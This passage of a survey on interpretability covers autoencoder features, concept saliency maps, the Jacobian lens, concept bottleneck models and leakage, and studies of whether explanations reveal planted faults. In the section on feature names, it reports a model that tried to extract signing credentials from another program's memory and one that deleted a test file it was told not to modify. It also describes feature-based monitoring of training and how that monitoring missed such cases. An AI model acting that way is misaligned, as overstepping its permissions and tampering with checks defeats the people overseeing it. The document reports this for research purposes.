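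On several forums, steering with the selected features did about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Some of the improvement over *AxBench* comes from the choice of concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* used the same strength for all. But the choice of concepts doesn't explain all of the improvement, because most of the gap between steering and prompting had closed when they looked only at whether the text included the concept.

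Leaving out the filter for effects on the output made little difference. Features chosen only because they were active in posts about a topic could usually make the model write about that topic. This is some evidence that the features' names are accurate, but it covers only 50 carefully selected pairs per forum and layer, from an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. The selection also used labels, although the autoencoder had found the features without them.

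Researchers have also questioned whether they need autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those an autoencoder learns. They used gradients to trace how these neurons contribute to an output, without training a second network or losing the information it would fail to reconstruct.

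### Comparisons with random features

In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues adapted the randomisation tests used for saliency maps by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic naming as features from trained models. Even a random network passes on information about its input, so a feature may respond consistently to certain words although the network has learned nothing about them. A good name is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

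Korznikov and colleagues first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder may therefore miss the rare concepts that an audit most needs to find.

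They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping one part random. Three versions differed in what they held fixed:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

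The soft-frozen version did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders. With BatchTopK, it scored 0.88 for automatic naming, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary version. It did as well as ordinary autoencoders on a test of causal editing, in which researchers replace some of a word's features to change one fact about it, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

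But the soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so training can choose $u$ to point almost exactly at a useful feature. The result then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, while a random direction would typically have one of about 0.02. The soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal.

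The fully frozen versions are a stricter control, and they did clearly worse than ordinary autoencoders on some tests. With JumpReLU, an ordinary autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. In causal editing with BatchTopK, the ordinary version scored about 0.72–0.74, the frozen decoder 0.57–0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. But in one setting the frozen decoder equalled the ordinary autoencoder, at 0.70, on a test of how well the best single feature detects a known concept. With so many features to choose from, one is likely to match the concept by chance.

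Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders. The results support this criticism for two tests, automatic naming and the detection of known concepts. The reconstruction and causal editing tests do distinguish learned features from fully random ones, though by less than one might expect.

### When a name does not predict an effect

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which a feature's name would have been a poor guide to its effect. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit a signed code change, but it didn't have the credentials to sign. It searched the file system for them, then tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature named "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search and peaked when the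 model proposed reading the memory.

Suppressing the feature made the model search less and go about the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying the feature also made the model search less, although the feature's name might suggest the opposite. The model more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

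Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. On this account, the action becomes more likely at low strength because it is more prominent, while at high strength the negative judgement leads to a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, such as "disgusted", but the similarities were small, with a cosine of about 0.13 for the top three, so this evidence is only suggestive. Whatever the explanation, someone who tested the feature in only one direction, or at one strength, could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what it does.

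In a different experiment in the same system card, suppression did increase the model's cooperation with misuse. Researchers suppressed three directions related to the model's recognition that it was being tested or monitored. Each direction, much like a CAV, came from the difference in activations between paired prompts that did and didn't describe that situation, rather than from an autoencoder. Suppressing unrelated directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect.

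Anthropic also used autoencoder features to monitor training, flagging transcripts in which a worrying feature was unusually active. It had to discard many groups of transcripts where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that mentioned it. This method also missed things. In one transcript, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Written descriptions of its activations, generated by another tool, repeatedly mentioned grading, but no autoencoder feature for grading was active. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned one, although such descriptions can also contain invented details.

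A feature can have effects besides the one its name suggests. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features in the small model Phi-3 Mini made it refuse more unsafe prompts and resist attacks spread over several messages. Amplifying them also made the model refuse more harmless prompts and perform worse overall.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search that relies less on names. The researchers studied models that began to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on bad advice. They compared feature activations before and after fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Before relying on any feature's description, they steered with each one to see whether reactivating it improved the model's behaviour.

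### Drawing where a concept appears

Several methods combine concepts with saliency maps, to show both what a network found in an image and where.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If three channels in a hidden layer have relevances of 4, 3 and −1 for the class "zebra", ordinary LRP passes all three down to the pixels together. Concept relevance propagation sets two of them to zero and passes down the other, which gives a map of the pixels behind that channel's contribution. Repeating this for each channel gives three maps that add up to the ordinary one, because each step of LRP divides relevance in fixed proportions. To find out what a channel represents, the user looks at the images in which it was most relevant to the output, which may not be those in which it was most active.

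The ConEx method instead starts from the names of visual attributes, which a language model lists for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model then locates these attributes in the photographs. For each attribute found often enough, ConEx computes a CAV by taking the average activation of 100 segments showing the attribute and subtracting the average activation of 100 segments showing other attributes. On ImageNet, this produced 3,602 concepts without manual labelling.

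To map where a concept appears in an image, ConEx averages the concept's CAV over the positions in the layer, which gives one weight per feature map. It then uses these weights in the Grad-CAM formula in place of the averaged gradients. The resulting map shows where the concept is, whether or not the network used it, so ConEx multiplies the map by LRP scores for the class. Finally, it blanks out the concept's region, measures how much the class's probability drops, and uses this drop to weight the concept in a combined map.

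Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by revealing pixels (insertion) or removing them (deletion) in order of their scores. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. Higher values are better for insertion, and lower values are better for deletion.

| Attribution method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, in ConEx | Deletion, alone | Deletion, in ConEx |
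|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |
| LRP | Not given | 59.21 | Not given | 8.34 |

Every method improved inside ConEx, and the choice of method mattered much less. But ConEx weights its concepts by blanking out regions and measuring the drop in probability, which is nearly what the deletion test measures, so its maps contain information that most rival maps lack. ConEx also did best on a benchmark of artificial birds, where researchers can remove whole parts such as a beak or a wing. This test is more independent, but it used a fixed list of parts, so it didn't test how well ConEx discovers concepts.

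In one study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the matching concept from five options. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, another discovery method. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but not that the network relied on them.

ConEx is also unlikely to find an unexpected concept, because its candidates come from a language model's description of the class. It selects concepts partly by how well their segments cover the object, which makes it less likely to choose anything in the background. Elisha and colleagues present the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength, but it is a weakness for someone trying to discover whether a network relies on them.

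The full method draws maps only for convolutional networks, because patch vectors in a vision transformer mix information from different parts of the picture. Eggen and colleagues adapt TCAV to transformers by calculating a derivative along the CAV for each token and taking the attention weights into account. A simple weighted average shows how attention weights can reverse the result. If three tokens have derivatives of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, their plain average is 0.17, so the concept seems to raise the logit. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the average is −0.09, so it seems to lower the logit. Weighting helps only if the attention weights reflect which tokens mattered, and in the earlier experiments they often didn't.

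The same paper uses attention to approximate the Shapley values behind SHAP, which normally require many runs of the model. Eggen and colleagues replace the model's output with a quantity calculated from attention weights and their gradients, as in Grad-SAM. In the simplest version, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of their individual scores, so each token's Shapley value is the score it already had.

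### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens also finds concepts without labelled examples, but it names them with words from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the lens, which identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text.

A gradient can answer this for a single prompt, but the answer depends on what that prompt happens to be about. The lens therefore averages over 1,000 prompts:

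$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t'\ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The matrix $J_\ell$ (the average Jacobian) describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ typically affects the last layer. The model already has a matrix $W_U$ that converts the last layer's activations into a logit for each token. Combining the two gives

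$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token. Apart from the rescaling, a word's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. It therefore resembles gradient × input, except that the gradient is an average over other prompts.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the gradient of the logit for "zebra" is (1, 2) in one prompt and (1, −2) in another. The average is (1, 0), so the lens gives an activation of (0.5, 3) a score of 0.5. The first unit raises the logit in both prompts, so its effect remains in the average. The second unit's effect has opposite signs in the two prompts and cancels out, even though its activation of 3 would change the logit by 6 in either prompt. The lens therefore finds general tendencies to say a word but misses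 effects that vary between contexts.

An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to activations from earlier layers, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the two methods agree in the last few layers and that the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier layers where the logit lens does not, although both give mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The paper also compares the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer and tends to skip the intermediate steps.

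In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the text. When the model had to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby".

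They repeated the exchange for 14 categories, such as countries and animals. The new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. To see whether other directions would work as well, they computed a direction for each concept from prompts asking the model to talk about it. They split this direction into a part made up of 16 lens directions and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the original direction's variance but succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

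Some of this follows from the design of the lens, which selects directions by their effect on the words the model writes. The arithmetic example is more informative because "nine" was an intermediate step that the model never had to write. But finding a concept with the lens doesn't by itself show that the model used that concept. The lens is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token.

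The lens takes a lot of computation to set up. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* explains that each prompt requires one backward pass per dimension of the activation. For a model with 4,000 dimensions, 1,000 prompts would take four million backward passes. After setup, reading an activation takes only a matrix multiplication, and the same matrix works for every prompt.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an independent test on 60 prompts, found that J-Lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next word at all 11 layers. This is a reason not to use J-Lens to predict the next word, at least in a small model. The result doesn't contradict the main claim, because J-Lens also averages over later positions and is meant to find words the model isn't about to write.

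*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. The reviewer expects many false positives and doubts that the lens will reliably flag everything important, but thinks auditors could eventually use it alongside sparse autoencoders, partly because it is easier to make.

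## Models built to predict through concepts

TCAV and similar methods test for a concept in a network that may never have learned it. The alternative is to train a network to predict named concepts first and then compute its output from them. Researchers tried this approach in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea. Been Kim, a co-author, had also worked on TCAV.

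### From a photograph to a species

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The function $g$ turns an input $x$ into a score for each concept, and the function $f$ turns those scores into the output. Training can minimise two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

The first loss penalises errors in the output $y$ and the second errors in the concepts $c_j$, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Koh and colleagues call minimising both losses together joint training. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first, and $f$ then learns from the scores $g$ predicts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted scores only when the model is in use. All three methods need concept labels for the training data but not for new inputs.

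One task in *Concept Bottleneck Models* was to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, using a linear final layer. Suppose a smaller model uses three concepts to distinguish two species, and is given a photo of a goldfinch with its wings in shadow. Each concept's contribution to a species' total is the concept's score multiplied by its weight for that species.

| Concept | Score | Contribution to "goldfinch" | Contribution to "yellow warbler" |
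|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |
| Black wings | 0.2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Logit | | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The model predicts "yellow warbler". A birdwatcher sees that the wings are black and changes the model's score for black wings to 1. The goldfinch logit rises to 5.5, the warbler logit falls to 3.6, and the prediction becomes "goldfinch". This shows how the output depends on that score, but not what the model would predict from a photograph of the same bird with different wings, which the causal concept effect measures.

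On the bird identification task, the jointly trained model had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Independent training raised the error rate to 24.0%. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with a radiologist's recorded values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections from existing labels, so they didn't test whether a doctor working with the model would choose the right concepts to correct.

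Training a network to predict concepts also made the concepts easier to read from it. The bottleneck models got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong.

### When a score carries more than its name

The contributions in the table are a good explanation only if each score reflects its own concept alone. Researchers call it leakage when a score also carries other information. If the score for black wings also varied with the bird's size, for example, the final layer could learn to use the size, and the table would still list the effect under black wings.

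Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee x-rays with one concept instead of ten. Predicting the severity of arthritis from the true value of a single concept gave errors of 0.59–0.80. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors of only 0.44–0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten, so their single score must have contained information about severity that the concept did not. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those for the true values.

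Joint training encourages leakage because $g$ can lower the first loss by encoding useful information in its scores. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, also found leakage with sequential training, where $g$ is trained without the output labels. They used handwritten digits with no fours or fives, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a network given only the two predicted scores classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing.

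This is possible because a score reflects how close an image comes to showing the concept. Suppose nines score 0.10 for "is a four" because they look a little like fours, and eights score 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 then separates nines from eights, even though neither is a four. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores more generally as a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions that preserves some of its structure.

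Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When only one of those two is present, the answer depends on the third. The best possible AUC (the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half) from those two concepts alone is therefore 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts also encoded the third property.

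This affects corrections as well as explanations, because changing a score to 1 also erases any other information the score carried. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss too little weight on the x-rays, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the model slightly less accurate.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for individual concepts. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg. They suspect that the saliency methods were partly responsible. Another possible explanation is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a network that recognises the species can predict the leg colour without using the part of the image that shows the legs.

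### Remedies and their costs

Independent training prevents the final layer from learning to use hidden information, because that layer is trained only on true concept labels. On the bird task, it was about four percentage points less accurate than joint training. Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.10 and 0.01, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts carried a good deal of information about the digits. Adding an unlabelled unit for missing concepts didn't work reliably either, since the unit often failed to learn the missing property. Removing correlations between concepts was also unreliable, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

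Later work has tried to measure leakage and to design models that resist it. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a remedy that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022 and describes models that explicitly represent the correlations between concepts. Not everyone agrees that all leakage is bad, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. Leakage made the predictions accurate in the experiment with the missing property, but it is a problem for someone who relies on the explanation or wants to correct a concept.

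Labelling is another obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues describe "label-free" models, which score each concept by using CLIP to measure how similar the image is to a written description, and "post-hoc" models, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. Both reduce labelling work, but similarity scores are also graded, so the same leakage can occur.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

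Guide Labs, which Julius Adebayo co-founded after leading the randomisation tests of saliency maps, has built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that predicts through concepts. The company released the weights in February 2026, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) described the model in full that August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling is a diffusion model, so it learns to fill in hidden tokens and can write the tokens within a block of 64 in any order.

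No collection of labelled text was large enough to train the model. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller network to label about 11 billion passages with those concepts. For a sample of concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the concept's typical words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

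The concept layer sits between the transformer and the step that produces logits. It splits the transformer's final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its direction. The second sum covers 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the last step is linear, the logit of a token $y$ with weights $W_y$ splits in the same way:

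$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y) + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The breakdown is exact, but that alone is little evidence that the explanation is good. Any model's vector can be split into arbitrary directions and a remainder that add up to the original. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large remainder would make an exact breakdown uninformative in practice, and they trained the model to keep the remainder small.

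An earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. When Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a smaller model, leaving out the remainder reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from about 36% to 31%. They kept the remainder, so information can bypass the concepts in Steerling, which is therefore not a bottleneck like the bird model.

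### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept layer's share of a prediction by adding up the absolute sizes of the parts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

The average share was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. These figures count named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a logit, the unnamed ones 3 and the remainder 0.5, the share is 89%, although the named concepts account for only 22%. The share would also be 89% if the named concepts contributed 3 and the unnamed ones 1. Contributions that cancel also inflate the share. If the concepts contribute 10 and −9 and the remainder contributes 1, the share is 95%, but the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

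Training also rewards a high combined share, since the unnamed concepts learn to reproduce everything in $h$ that the named concepts leave out. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the remainder matters little on those tasks, but it still combines named and unnamed concepts. Measuring how much the named concepts contribute would require removing the unnamed ones too and testing how well the model still predicts.

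Researchers still have to interpret the unnamed concepts after training, which a built-in vocabulary was supposed to make unnecessary. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* found that the unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35–0.45 for named ones, though the two groups overlapped considerably.

Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the logit would be correct, but its name would be incomplete. To discourage leakage, they replaced the model's concept strengths with the labels for part of the training, then phased this out in the last stages because no labels are available when the model is in use. A language model then rated how well the words each concept promotes match its name, and the instruction-following version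 averaged 3.81 out of 5. That rating would not reveal information hidden in when or how strongly a concept is active.

In *Steerling-8B*, concepts affect the output at the last step, where each concept's contribution is part of the logit. A forum commenter on the release objected that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even though the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The objection is more convincing if it is about the concepts' names, since training can make a concept match its labels on familiar text without making it mean the same thing everywhere.

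An exact breakdown also did not guarantee control. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations in earlier layers. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active at any steering strength. Including steering in the training improved the results, but the average score, which combines fluency with presence of the concept, reached 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that extra training.

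### What the concept layer costs

To test whether the concept layer's penalty grows with model size, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that generate one token at a time. They conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed penalty. Their measures of interpretability, including the combined share, improved as compute increased.

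The loss of the models with concepts fell faster as compute increased. Madsen and colleagues are cautious about this result because the concept layer handicaps the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million, but 4% in Steerling. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was 2.72. This supports the claim up to eight billion parameters, but the largest models in use are far bigger.

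The full-size comparison is with other developers' models from 2023 to early 2025, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 11% |
| Instruction-following model, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 26% |

The base model is thus roughly within the 10% that Madsen and colleagues claim, and it beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. The version people would use as an assistant is much further behind. Neither gap shows how much interpretability alone lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data, compute and architecture.

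### The case against explaining finished models

Madsen and colleagues argue that training rewards a model only for its predictions, so nothing makes the model suitable for explanations added afterwards. They attribute the known faults of probes, gradients and methods that blank out words to this shared cause. Equally accurate models can also work differently inside, so even a faithful explanation may describe something that arose by chance in one training run.

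They therefore set two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict what happens when someone intervenes, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Steerling meets the second condition for missing words because it was trained throughout on text with hidden tokens. A hidden token is therefore a more natural baseline for Steerling than a vector of zeros.

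The argument shows that ordinary training does not guarantee a reliable explanation, but reliable explanations may still be possible. Madsen and colleagues accept that each method can succeed in principle, and researchers can still test an explanation of a finished model by intervening on the model. The point about equally accurate models matters less to an auditor, who wants to know how one particular model works, including whatever it learned by chance.

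Most deployed models were not built to predict through concepts. A hospital or regulator that has to examine one can't choose how it was trained, so the only options are to explain it afterwards or replace it. Adding a concept layer to a finished network is a compromise, but it leaves the layers underneath unchanged.

That limit also applies to Steerling. Its concept layer explains the step from concepts to words, but 32 ordinary transformer layers determine which concepts become active. To trace a concept back to the prompt, Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients, following a path from the vector for a hidden token to the vector for the actual word. Each training input contains either the hidden token or the word, so the model has learned both ends of this path but none of the mixtures in between. Madsen and colleagues, however, say that the path consists of states the model was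 trained on.

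## Whether explanations help people find a model's faults

A hospital that receives a finished model needs to know whether an explanation would expose a fault in it. Researchers can test this by planting a fault and seeing which methods reveal it. They can also ask people to look for the fault using the explanations, because an explanation may contain the right information in a form that nobody notices.

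### Planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee x-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

To recreate the problem, they trained networks on knee x-rays, hand x-rays (to estimate a child's stage of development) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as a cue in the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images without it moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

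They tested four gradient methods, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on the network's loss for a given image. For the gradient methods, they measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the cue. They treat an SSIM of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand x-rays that contain the cue:

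| Cue and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, sound network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, faulty network | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Someone who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can see it highlighted in the explanation of a tagged image. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag most clearly, although it had failed the randomisation tests. None of the methods revealed the blur.

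Even a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network depends on it, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it (second row). On the dog photographs, the raw gradient's map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

TCAV did better. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, it detected the faulty networks and did not flag the sound one, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. Influence functions could also reveal a known cue. If the user chose an image with the cue, the top-ranked training images for a faulty network contained it more often.

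### When nobody suspects the cue

TCAV tests only concepts that the user supplies, so Adebayo and colleagues checked whether a hidden fault would change the scores for six parts of the hand that radiologists examine. The scores did not differ significantly between the faulty and sound networks. Six concepts are too few to show that the scores were the same, but they would have given an engineer no reason to suspect a tag.

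For the gradient methods, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on x-rays without the tag. The SSIM was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35–0.39 for the others. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. But by their own scale, 0.35–0.39 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did change. The maps of two sound networks might differ just as much, since each training run starts from different random values. The engineer in the example also has only one network, so can't make this comparison.

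Discovering concepts automatically can partly solve this problem. ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups them, could in principle isolate a tag without anyone naming it. But when Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the images, and the step was ineffective for stripes and blur.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training examples, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

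| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That is a little too strong for SmoothGrad and TCAV, since unwarned participants who saw either one rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while the control group rated the two models the same. But these unwarned participants still gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well use a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

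### Information that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown cue, even if people can't see it. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple images of shapes. They then trained another network to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a sound network, and tested it on explanations from networks left out of its training.

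For the square, it was right 80% of the time with heatmaps, 89% with influential examples and 72% with extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. When the heatmaps were of images from the affected class that didn't contain the square, it was right 84% of the time. So explanations of ordinary images can also reveal a fault.

This is good evidence that the information exists, but an engineer could hardly use it in the same way. The second network had learned from labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which had the cue it had to detect. An engineer has only one network to examine and doesn't know which cue to look for.

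Cardozo and colleagues also questioned SSIM. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, where a perfect heatmap scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found scores close to zero for pairs of random images, so the scores evidently depend on the kind of image and noise. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues doesn't rely on SSIM.

### Predicting the network's answers

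Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a different test of understanding in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images along with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. Explanations that revealed a general rule should improve these predictions.

Researchers collected data from 1,150 online workers. After screening, each of three tasks had about 240 participants, divided among eight conditions: six attribution methods, no explanation, and a control map that showed what stands out in a picture without using the network.

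- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families that untrained people can't tell apart by leaf shape.
- **Foxes.** An ImageNet classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and participants had to learn when.

In the two animal tasks, the network misclassified about half of the pictures, so someone who simply named the animal correctly would score about 50%.

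In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) later applied the same design to concept explanations. They tested ACE and two versions of their own method, CRAFT. One showed only the concepts for each class, and the full version also showed where each concept appeared in the image. The table gives participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

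| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
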